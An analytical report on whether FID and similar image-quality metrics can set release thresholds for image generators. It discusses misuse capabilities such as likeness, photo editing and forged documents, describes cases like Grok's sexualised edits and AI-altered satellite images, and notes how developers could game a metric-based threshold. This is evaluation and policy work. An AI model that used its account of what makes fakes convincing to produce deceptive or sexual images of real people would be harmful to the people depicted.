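# Can standard image-quality metrics anchor responsible release thresholds?

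## What would it take for a metric to anchor a release decision?

An image generator is a model that makes or edits images from a text description, reference images, or both. Researchers score these models with a few standard metrics. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a batch of generated images differs from a batch of real ones. Precision and recall make the same comparison but score realism and variety separately. Preference scores come from models trained to predict which image people would prefer. Researchers mostly use these metrics to compare models.

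A release threshold is a level of measured capability or risk at which a developer must withhold a model, restrict it, or add safeguards such as refusals and filters. A metric anchors the threshold when the developer defines that level as a value of the metric. For image generators, the obvious capability to worry about is producing convincing fake photographs of real, named people.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

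Most current image generators use diffusion designs, according to Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. Training adds noise to real images until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise and applies the model repeatedly. Rough structure appears first and detail later, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls coarse-to-fine refinement. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer every step. In one set of experiments in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025), a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with about three billion parameters took 25 steps to produce each 512-by-512-pixel image. Starting from new noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a user who dislikes the first result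 can try again.

Most systems also have a guidance scale, a setting that makes the model follow its prompt more strongly. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × (estimate with prompt) − w × (estimate without prompt)

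When the guidance weight w is 0, there is no guidance. As w rises, individual images look more faithful but the set becomes less varied, and at high values the colours become saturated. Ho and Salimans tested this on small images generated from a category, such as a dog breed, instead of a written prompt. Raising w from 0.1 to 4.0, without retraining, increased one model's FID from 1.55 to 26.22 (lower is better). *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found the same loss of variety in an early Stable Diffusion model when its guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

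Metrics such as FID compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones using a feature extractor, a trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that images with similar content get similar numbers. They don't compare pixels directly because two photographs of the same face can differ at nearly every pixel. Fidelity is how realistic the individual samples are, and diversity is how much of the real variety they cover. A generator that produced the same flawless portrait every time would have high fidelity and almost no diversity. It would be a poor model of human faces, but it could still be a good tool for a forger who wanted that one face.

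### The release options

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of release, from a fully closed system through staged, hosted, programmatic and downloadable access to a fully open one. Four choices matter most for a threshold: the developer can withhold the model, give limited access to testers or vetted customers, offer it as a hosted service with safeguards, or publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to run and alter. Alibaba has made both of the last two choices for different models. Wu and colleagues list Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro as a hosted service and Qwen-Image 2.1 as an open-weight model.

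On a hosted service, the developer can refuse prompts, monitor accounts and fix a filter that fails. With open weights, those controls work only if the user cooperates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that users can remove safeguards far more easily from an open-weight model, and that nobody can recall weights after publication. Running a published model still takes hardware and some skill, so not everyone can use it, a distinction that Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) develop in *Beyond Release*. But a motivated forger who lacks the hardware or the skill needs to find only one person who has both.

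### The threshold rule and its two errors

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish the quantities a threshold might use. Training compute is easy to measure early but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability is a better proxy. Risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is the most principled choice, but current estimates of it are unreliable. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk estimates to help set them. Most developers of advanced AI use capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

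The simplest rule is "restrict if the score passes t". (For FID, where lower is better, passing t means falling below it.) This rule can fail in two ways, which two invented models will illustrate. Suppose a developer scores image quality from 0 to 100, sets t at 70, and considers a model dangerous if viewers mistake at least 30% of its fake photographs of named people for real ones.

Model A garbles street signs and crowds and scores 64, so the developer releases it. But the model is dangerous, because its close-up portraits are excellent and viewers accept 45 in 100 of the fakes as real. Model B produces beautiful landscapes and illustrations and scores 82, so the developer restricts it. Its portraits of named people don't resemble them, and viewers accept only 5 in 100. Restricting this harmless model takes a useful tool from illustrators and small studios with no gain in safety.

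Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, count both errors as serious and say that needless restriction can erode trust in an evaluation, so that people discount it when a real danger appears. Moving t usually trades one error for the other. In the example, no value of t gets both models right, because the score puts them in the wrong order for this purpose. Any t below 64 restricts both models, any t above 82 releases both, and any t in between gets both wrong.

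The right t also depends on how the model is released. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public API, below 1 for gated access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. They built the method for cyber and biological misuse, but the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose a model would cause 60 units of harm a year through a public API, and society tolerates 100. If open weights triple the exposure, the same model would cause 180. A developer could then reasonably host the model without releasing its weights, so an open-weight release needs a stricter t than a hosted one.

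### Six tests for an anchor

Gekker and colleagues require that a capability threshold be reasonably convenient to measure, that it correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Image metrics need a more detailed list of requirements, because each of the following failures would produce one of the two errors.

**Test 1 is relevance.** The score must rise with the capability of concern. Model A shows what happens when it doesn't, and such a case is plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. A metric's name doesn't establish what it measures, either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models, most of them language models, on 56 benchmarks. Safety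 benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Almost everything about image generators has improved over the years, so any two scores will correlate across a long enough run of models. Better evidence would come from models of similar general quality that differ in how well they fake a named person.

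**The second test is whether the metric has an absolute scale.** A fixed number must mean the same thing for different models and in different years. A leaderboard rating computed from people's votes between pairs of models' images has trouble passing this test because it is relative to the other models in the pool. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) shows what an absolute scale might look like for language models. It rates each task on 18 kinds of demand, from level 0 up to 5 and beyond, then estimates the levels a model can handle. The result does not depend on which other models anyone tested. A comparable scale for images would tie its levels to tasks, such as producing a portrait that holds up at a glance or, at a higher level, under close inspection.

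**Test 3: precision near the threshold.** (This is precision in the everyday sense, unrelated to the metric of that name.) Suppose the line is 30 accepted fakes in 100 and a model's true rate is 33. With 100 independent judgements, chance alone puts the measured rate below 30 roughly one time in four. With 2,500 judgements, that happens less than one time in a thousand. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a general version. Let y\* be the threshold, y the model's true level of danger, and r the sensitivity of the tests at each level. The chance of missing a crossing is then

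P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y.

If r is 2 throughout, a model 0.5 units over the line goes undetected 37% of the time, and a model 1.5 units over goes undetected 5% of the time. The formula does not include sensitivity below y\*, so a metric that finely separates terrible generators from mediocre ones may be no help at the line.

**Test 4: worst case.** The score must reflect the worst outputs a determined user can get, as well as the average. Someone making a fake can generate many images and keep the best. If only 2% of a model's attempts are convincing and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An average would show only the 2% success rate. Wu and colleagues point out that low prices make repeated attempts affordable and that conversational editing lets a user repair flaws one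 by one, so they want security evaluations to follow whole sequences of edits. Bova and colleagues use the highest level of danger found in testing as their estimate, and treat it as a lower bound because a more skilled tester might find more. If the model's weights are released, the user can also retrain it.

**Test 5 is resistance to gaming.** Developers usually want high scores, but a release threshold gives a developer who wants to ship a reason to look less capable. Koessler and colleagues raise the same worry about risk estimates, since a threshold may encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. Changing the guidance strength, w, could be an easy way to game FID. Under the rule "restrict if FID falls below 5", Ho and Salimans's model would be restricted at w = 0.1 but not at w = 4.0, even though the weights are identical and individual images look better at w = 4.0. Anyone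 who downloaded the weights could change the setting back. An anchor therefore needs either a fixed protocol or a search for the most dangerous settings, and the search is safer when users control the settings.

**Test 6: availability before release.** The developer must be able to compute the score while it can still act on the result. Counts of real-world incidents come too late, and a release of open weights can't be undone. This test is in tension with Test 1. Training compute is known very early but is a weak indicator of faked portraits, while actual harm is what the rule is meant to limit but nobody can observe it in advance. A usable anchor has to be available earlier than data on harm and be more closely related to harm than training compute is.

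### Why ranking is the weaker task

Suppose a metric converts a model's capability c into a score s = g(c), where g always increases. That is enough to rank models correctly, because stretching or shifting the scale preserves their order. The threshold rule also requires knowing t = g(c\*), where c\* is the level at which the capability becomes dangerous, and g must then stay fixed. If a laboratory switches to a new set of reference photographs and every model's score rises by 8 points, the ranking stays the same, but an unchanged model that used to score 65 now scores 73 and crosses a threshold of 70.

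In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) distinguish relative evaluation, which is used to find the best model, from absolute evaluation, which is used to decide whether a given model is good. They note that research papers often settle for relative evaluation, and conclude that no current fidelity or diversity metric is suitable for absolute evaluation. Success at ranking models is evidence that a metric measures something, but it doesn't establish the score at which danger begins.

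A threshold based on rankings, which would restrict any model clearly more capable than those already public, can drift upward as new models are released. If each release may exceed the best public model by 3 points, ten releases can add 30 points without any of them breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same objection to the similar idea of marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds to a chosen baseline: small increases can add up to a large one. A ranking-based threshold has some appeal, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is free to download. But to notice the drift, a developer or regulator would need to compare the tenth model with a fixed line, which is the judgement that the ranking was supposed to replace.

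## Which capabilities does a release decision need to track?

A developer must decide which capability a metric should track before checking whether the metric is relevant, and "misuse" is too broad a category for this. Someone forging a receipt and someone making a sexual fake of a classmate need different things from an image generator, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. A misuse-relevant capability is something a model can do that makes a specific harm easier. Seven of these capabilities account for most recorded cases of misuse.

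### Seven capabilities

The most obvious capability to track is producing an image that passes as a photograph. The realism required depends on the viewer, since a picture in a social media feed may get a second's glance while a specialist examines an X-ray. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17 radiologists viewed X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before the radiologists knew the study's purpose, 41% spontaneously identified the ChatGPT-4o images as AI-generated. Once they knew fakes were present, they distinguished those images from real X-rays with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

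Likeness is how recognisable a generated face is as a particular real person. A model may have been trained on so many photographs of a celebrity that a name in the prompt is enough to produce a likeness. For anyone else, the user supplies a photograph and the model reproduces the face in a new image, which extends the risk from public figures to everyone who has posted a picture online. Meta made this very easy in July 2026, when its Muse Image model let users generate images of a person by typing the handle of that person's public Instagram account (Bradbury, 2026, *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you*). The setting that allowed this was on by default at launch, and Meta did not notify the person.

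Keeping a person consistent across several images is a separate skill from reproducing a real person's likeness, because a model can do it for someone who doesn't exist. A forger needs this skill only to fake several pictures of the same event, such as a meeting shown from five angles. Such a set can be more convincing than a single fake because people tend to treat agreement between pictures as confirmation.

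A model that edits uploaded photographs changes one part and leaves the rest largely as it was. Much of the realism comes from the original, because a camera recorded the room, the light and the face. So a model that generates mediocre images from scratch may still be dangerous as an editor.

Forged documents need text that is both legible and correct. Receipts made with an earlier OpenAI model often contained sums that didn't add up, which people rarely notice but software detects immediately.

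A model's ability to generate sexual content depends partly on its training data, because a developer can filter out explicit images. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company uses classifiers to reduce such material. On a hosted service, refusals can also hide what the model can generate.

The last capability, low cost per attempt, doesn't show in any single image. Suppose an attempt costs 4 cents and 2% of attempts are convincing. A user needs 50 attempts on average to get one convincing image, at a cost of $2. In general,

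expected cost per convincing image = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that convince

Halving the price of each attempt helps a forger as much as doubling the success rate, but an image-quality metric can reflect only the success rate. Speed also matters, because a forger who needs ten seconds to make and inspect each result can make 50 attempts in about eight minutes.

Most harms need several capabilities in the same image, and separate scores don't show how often they occur together. Suppose a model gets the likeness right in 60% of attempts and produces a convincing photograph in 50%. If every convincing photograph also has the right face, 50% of attempts succeed at both. If the successes overlap as little as possible, only 10% do (60 + 50 − 100). Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing these properties together, in the decision the fake is meant to influence. They don't combine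 the properties into a single risk score because public sources lack shared tasks and calibrated weights.

### Fakes of real people

A false photograph of a politician usually needs both likeness and realism, because its purpose is to make people believe that something happened. Wu and colleagues list several from 2026. Fact-checkers debunked synthetic group portraits that linked New York politician Zohran Mamdani and other public figures to Jeffrey Epstein. In July, Google's watermark detector helped expose a hoax picture of a senator in hospital. In September, a fake photograph of Donald Trump kissing an aide circulated online.

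Intimate fakes work differently. The largest documented case involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social platform X. The fullest public account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which presents findings under Canada's privacy law for businesses. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at preserving a person's face in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including pictures of other users. Within days, users were bypassing the safeguards to make sexualised images of identifiable people, including children.

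Estimates of the volume vary. News reports put it at 1.8 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million over the same days, including more than 23,000 images of children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, analysed over 20,000 images generated by Grok around the turn of the year and found people in minimal attire in more than half. The Commissioner took no position on the exact number but concluded that such images were present on the companies' platforms.

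This harm depended on likeness, photo editing, sexual content and low cost much more than on deceiving anyone. It arose mainly through Grok's own account on X, which posted its pictures as public replies, so viewers could see that AI had made them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada treats an image of an identifiable person as that person's information whether or not the scene is real, and lists psychological harm alongside reputational and financial harm. Greater realism can make the harm worse, for example by making an extortionist's threat more credible. But a threshold based only on how many fakes viewers accept as real could pass a model that can be used to humiliate people with pictures nobody believes.

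The Commissioner's chronology also lists no new image model between July and the surge in December. The notable change was the addition of the button, which made the abuse so easy. If the model stayed the same, its FID would have been the same before and after the button was added.

### Fake satellite images

An image can deceive without showing a person. In March 2026, the Taipei Times (2026) reported that Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, had posted a "before vs after" picture as proof that US radar equipment at a base in Qatar had been destroyed. Researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), which appears to describe the same episode, reports that genuine satellite images later showed damage at the Bahrain base, but not the damage shown in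 the fake.

On 30 July 2026 Google made this kind of edit available in Google Earth. Horowitz (2026) invited users to zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see (*Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*). Google's Nano Banana 2 model then produced a picture based on the site's satellite, aerial and 3D imagery. The suggested uses were harmless, such as showing a class what Pompeii looked like before the eruption or planning a lakeside cabin.

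Google removed the feature a day later, saying that people were sharing screenshots that appeared to violate its policies. NPR had easily generated pictures of floods around the US Capitol and of a burning Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, tried several invented disasters, including a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and reported that the tool refused none of them. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reported that Google defended the feature by saying that the pictures carried a watermark and that other people could not see them in the main Google Earth view.

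Making these fakes required a convincing aerial view and the ability to edit real imagery, but no faces and hardly any text. Their setting also mattered, because investigators use Google Earth to check whether other pictures are true, and van Ess objected that the fakes would now come from inside that tool. Google withdrew the feature but not the model, and Wu and colleagues still list Nano Banana 2 among the generators available in October. A score for the model alone would have been the same for the product Google withdrew and the ones it kept.

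### Forged documents

A forged receipt needs correct text in a plausible layout but no face. A forged identity card also needs a portrait, and if the forger wants to pass as a particular person, the portrait must resemble that person. Wu and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Chinese outlets Jiemian News and ThePaper investigated a false poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company was dissolving. In their own tests, reporters at both outlets also got a chat-based editor to replace the portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents.

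In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) thinks the danger from forged identity documents may be overestimated. He tested several publicly available model families, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux and Nano Banana, and judged the results as a forensic examiner would. The models imitated the general look of a document but not the physical traces of its manufacture, such as laser engraving or the glittering grain of iridescent ink. His study is qualitative, and newer models have appeared since.

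Whether a fake card passes depends largely on who checks it. A trained examiner may reject one that would satisfy a clerk looking at an emailed picture, and Vinogradov says that most people lack the knowledge to judge documents closely. He mentions media reports that fakes from an underground service called OnlyFake passed identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. But he suspects that such services rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, and use generative AI only as a supplement.

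Forgers may not need an image generator. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, had AI coding agents change the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents. The agents edited the text inside the PDF files, which kept the original fonts and layout, and produced 134 forgeries. Three people who had reviewed loan applications made 132 judgements on the forgeries without knowing that anything was false. They marked 115 files as clear, and 14 judgements (10.6%) raised a concern that traced to the forgery.

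All 14 concerned mismatched account or taxpayer numbers, which the researchers had knowingly left in. Reviewers raised no such concern about the 31 files without a mismatch. When they objected to a file's appearance, the genuine document had the same feature. Three reviewers are too few to establish a general detection rate, and the test included no genuine files, so it could not measure their false-alarm rate. Still, these forgeries looked right because the layout was real, so restricting an image generator would not have prevented them. A generator helps most when the forger has no suitable original to alter.

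### Documented harm and projected harm

The Grok images, the false picture of the base and the hoax photographs of politicians all reached the public. The case for several other dangers rests on tests or reasonable inference. Journalists showed that Google's tool could make alarming satellite images, but didn't show that any of them deceived an audience. The X-ray experiment measured how well radiologists could recognise fakes and documented no harm to a patient. Image generators could supply paperwork for invoice fraud, but Wu and colleagues found no documented case attributed to a named image model in the published guidance on such fraud. In November 2025 a practitioner told ICAEW, an accountants' institute, "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." This is one person's experience from before the 2026 models, and he would not have counted a receipt that did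 fool him.

Every collection of cases has the same gap. Reports cover only fakes that somebody noticed and thought worth publicising, so they can't measure prevalence, and they seldom identify the generator. Wu and colleagues cite a larger dataset from Entrust, an identity-verification company, in which digital forgeries made up 57.46% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024. Entrust did not separate AI-generated forgeries from ordinary digital editing, and the percentage excludes fraud it didn't detect. X told the Canadian investigators that it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. Comparing that number with the worldwide estimates in the millions doesn't give a detection rate, because those estimates count generated images rather than removed posts and aren't limited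 to Canada.

For a release decision, the cases are more useful as evidence of what a harm requires. One well-documented incident can show that a combination of capabilities is sufficient for that harm, even if nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported.

### What generators could do by late 2026

Wu and colleagues surveyed the generators available on 1 October 2026 and based their table of capabilities entirely on the developers' own documentation. The table below groups the main claims by capability and adds evidence from other sources where available.

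| Capability | Hosted services | Open-weight models | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as a photograph | ChatGPT Images 2.5 has "heightened realism"; Nano Banana Pro produces images at up to 4K resolution | Alibaba claims that Qwen-Image 2.1 beats Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks | Vendors only |
| Likeness | Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro up to 3; Grok Imagine preserves the source face | Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to 10 reference images | Vendors; for Grok, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
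| Consistency across images | Nano Banana Pro keeps up to five characters consistent | No figure in the survey | Vendor only |
| Editing a photograph | ChatGPT Images 2.5, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Seedream 5.0 and Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro | Qwen-Image 2.1, including edits to a selected area | Mostly vendors; some tests by journalists |
| Legible text | ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, both in several languages | No specific claim in the survey | Mostly vendors |
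| Sexual content | Grok Imagine produced it in large volumes in the winter of 2025–26 | Not covered by the survey | Regulator and outside estimates |
| Low cost per attempt | Nano Banana 2 Lite and the cheaper Seedream 5.0 tiers | No fee per image, but the user pays for hardware and electricity | Vendors' prices |

OpenAI says that, without safeguards, the realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events than ChatGPT Images 2.0 did. It says the earlier model could already render dense text, search the web while preparing a picture, and make several images from one prompt. Web search can indirectly help a forger, since an accurate landmark or company logo makes an invented event more believable.

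Product specifications rarely include the numbers a threshold would need. An upload limit of 14 reference images doesn't show how often the person in the result is recognisable. Measuring that requires direct tests with viewers or face-matching software. Alibaba's claim for Qwen-Image 2.1, a model with about seven billion parameters, also needs independent testing, as a review in Tom's Hardware pointed out.

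The open-weight models matter more than their small share of the table suggests. Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts more reference images than Alibaba's own hosted Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, and it can edit photographs on a user's own computer. Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 and Ideogram 4.0 also have published weights. Ideogram's licence forbids commercial use of its weights, but someone already willing to commit fraud can ignore it. Going by their listed capabilities, anyone with the right hardware can download a model that combines photo editing with reference images of a real person, two of the capabilities behind the Grok images. The survey gives no figures for how well any of these open models preserves a face or what sexual content it can produce.

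## What does FID measure, and where does it fail?

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to check whether a method of training generative adversarial networks (GANs) gave better images. In a GAN, one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The usual check at the time was the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier can confidently name the object in each generated image and the whole set contains many kinds of object. The score agreed fairly well with human judgement, but its calculation didn't use any real images.

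FID compares generated images with real ones. To test it, Heusel and colleagues damaged images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and mixed unrelated pictures into a set of celebrity portraits. FID rose steadily as the damage increased. This was good evidence that the metric responds to obvious defects, but weaker evidence about whether it can detect the subtler differences between two good generators.

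### How to compute FID

The standard calculation has five steps:

1. Collect a reference set of real images and generate a set of the same size, normally 50,000 images each.
2. Resize the images and run them through Inception-V3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet.
3. Record the 2,048 numbers that the network computes for each image just before it picks a category. These are the image's features.
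4. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
5. Put the means and covariances into the formula below.

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance for the real images, μ_g and Σ_g are those for the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives a distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with those means and covariances, which is 0 when the means and covariances are identical.

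With only one feature, the formula reduces to

distance = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Four imaginary generators would score as follows:

| Generated data | Difference in means, squared | Difference in spread, squared | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
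| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half the values at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator with a shifted mean produces images that are wrong on average, the one with a standard deviation of 1.5 produces images that vary too much, and the one with 0.5 produces images that are too alike, yet all three get the same FID score. The generator with two spikes gets a perfect score even though it never produces anything in the middle, where real data are most common.

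### Visual noise can beat real photographs

The two spikes score 0 because FID depends only on means and covariances, and very different sets of images can share both. Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *What FID Hides* by adjusting 512 small images of random noise until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, much better than the 58.6 that a fresh set of 512 real photographs scored against the same reference. The experiment also worked on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, where the noise scored 31.1 and real images scored 76.0.

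Real photographs score 58.6 against other real photographs mainly because the sample is small. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers, and 512 images are far too few to estimate them. A set of 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions, and two random sets of photographs will vary in somewhat different ones. These chance differences raise the FID score, and the errors can't cancel out because the distance between two sets is never negative.

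The comparison unfairly favored Chen's noise, because Chen fitted it to the same 512 photographs that served as the reference, including the chance features of that sample. Still, a rule that restricted any model with an FID below 30 on 512 images would have restricted the noise but not a source of real photographs.

Larger samples lower the baseline FID for real images, but FID still can't distinguish sets of features that share a mean and covariance. In another experiment, Chen built an artificial set of features with two clusters and the same mean and covariance as real ones. With 2,000 samples in each set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and the real features scored 24.3. With 25,000 samples, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99.

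Ordinary training is unlikely to produce Chen's noise by accident, so this is mostly a weakness that someone would have to exploit on purpose. In everyday use, the bigger problem is that FID alone can't show whether a generator's images are too alike or too varied. FID was nearly the same whether Chen shrank the spread of real features by 20% or stretched it by 10%.

### Sample size and resizing move the score

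The drop from 24.3 to 1.99 for real images also shows how much FID depends on the number of samples. In 2020, Chong and Forsyth proposed a correction that computes the distance at several sample sizes, fits a line, and extrapolates to an infinite sample. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues tested this correction on 100,000 images from one diffusion model. The correction reduced the error, but the corrected score still kept falling as they added images.

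Image processing also affects FID, as Parmar and colleagues pointed out in 2022. When Stein and colleagues tried to reproduce the published FID of 4.30 for the face generator StyleGAN2-ada, they got 5.30. The whole difference came from the filter used to shrink the real photographs from 1,024 pixels across to 256. With the original filter, they got the published number exactly. Under a rule that restricts models with an FID below 5, the choice of filter would have determined whether the developer could release StyleGAN2-ada.

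The gap was larger for another face generator, a latent diffusion model (LDM). Its published FID was 4.98, but they got 8.11 with what they believed were the same settings. They never explained the difference, and the model's developers didn't reply to their email.

A regulator could remove most of this variation with a strict protocol that specifies the photographs, the number of samples, the resizing filter and the exact copy of Inception-V3. Two laboratories should then get almost the same FID for the same model, but that score might still not measure what the regulator needs to measure.

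### The features come from a network with no category for faces

A feature extractor learns features that help with its training task. Inception-V3 was trained to classify images into ImageNet categories, which include several kinds of cat but no "person" or "face". In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated how this affects FID. They added one image to a set of 49,999 generated images and traced which parts of the added image most influenced the score.

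For cats, the influential parts of the image were mostly on the cat. For FFHQ, a standard collection of portrait photographs, they were typically outside the person's face and matched the area of whatever ImageNet object the network predicted, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. When the researchers averaged the results over 50,000 generated portraits, FID was again more sensitive to the surroundings than to the face. This is a serious defect in a metric that is supposed to help decide whether a model can fake a person.

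They then tested whether matching the ImageNet categories alone could change the score. They sorted real portraits by the category Inception-V3 gave them and chose generated portraits so that each category appeared equally often in both sets. If 2% of the real portraits counted as "seat belt", so did 2% of the generated ones. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or about 11%, although the generator was the same and the faces were no more realistic. When they measured the same selection with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the distance fell by less than 1%.

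A developer who wanted to stay on the permitted side of a threshold could use the same method in reverse, discarding generated portraits until the categories no longer matched and FID rose. Someone looking at a few dozen of the images probably wouldn't notice.

The distortion can also happen by accident. Some GANs use a network trained on ImageNet as part of the discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated during training. The generator learns to reproduce ImageNet-like details that also lower FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe one such model, a version of FastGAN, whose FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's although people rated its images as worse.

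### The 2023 comparison with human judgement

Stein and colleagues ran the largest test of these metrics against human judgement. They collected 41 generators, including GANs, diffusion models and several older designs, and made 100,000 images with most of them. Each generator was trained on one of four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedroom photographs or FFHQ portraits. The researchers computed 17 metrics and paid more than 1,000 participants, who made 207,000 judgements on whether an image was real or generated. They measured the human error rate, which is the share of images that participants misjudged. A rate of 50% would mean that participants were only guessing.

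None of the metrics, in the form researchers normally used, correlated strongly with human judgement across the datasets. Diffusion models produced the most realistic images on every dataset except the portraits, where they did about as well as GANs. Yet FID often ranked them below GANs. On ImageNet, the GAN StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 2.91, and viewers misjudged 15% of the images. The latent diffusion model had a worse FID, 4.29, but viewers misjudged 31%. On the bedroom images, Projected-GAN, which uses an ImageNet-trained discriminator of the kind Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warned about, had an FID of 2.23, and viewers misjudged 14%. The diffusion model iDDPM had an FID of 4.54, and viewers misjudged 30%.

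Differences in diversity didn't explain the mismatch between FID and human judgments. FID also measures diversity, which a person judging one image at a time can't, so it would have been right to rank the diffusion models lower if their images had been realistic but repetitive. Stein and colleagues checked this with a separate measure of diversity and found that most of the diffusion models were closer to the real data than GigaGAN, a GAN with a better FID than most of them. They also found little sign that viewers had mistaken unusual photographs for fakes.

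Diversity did matter in one case, when the researchers ran the same diffusion model, DiT-XL-2, at two guidance scales. Raising the scale from 1.5 to 4.0 made its images less varied and worsened its FID from 2.80 to 17.24, consistent with Ho and Salimans's earlier finding that stronger guidance raises FID. But viewers found the individual images slightly harder to tell from real ones, and their error rate rose from 29% to 33%.

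These results are now mostly of historical interest as a ranking of generators, because the models date from 2023 or earlier, their images were at most 256 pixels across, and none of them could draw a named person on request. The results are still useful for judging the metrics because the study compared many models on the same data. If a metric couldn't identify the more convincing of two simple face generators, we would need new evidence before relying on it to compare better ones.

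### Where a better feature extractor helps

Stein and colleagues concluded that the main fault was in the Inception features. They recommended keeping the Fréchet formula but taking the features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without category labels. DINOv2 learns to produce similar features for different views of the same picture, which pushes it less toward a single nameable object than training as a classifier would. In their tests, the influential regions usually covered the main subject and the overall structure of the image.

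The study's published averages are enough to calculate how well each distance correlates with the human error rate. A perfect metric would have a correlation of −1, because viewers should make more mistakes when the distance is smaller.

| Images | Number of models | Correlation of FID with human error | Correlation of DINOv2 distance with human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.77 |
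| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.13 | −0.92 |
| Portraits | 9 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

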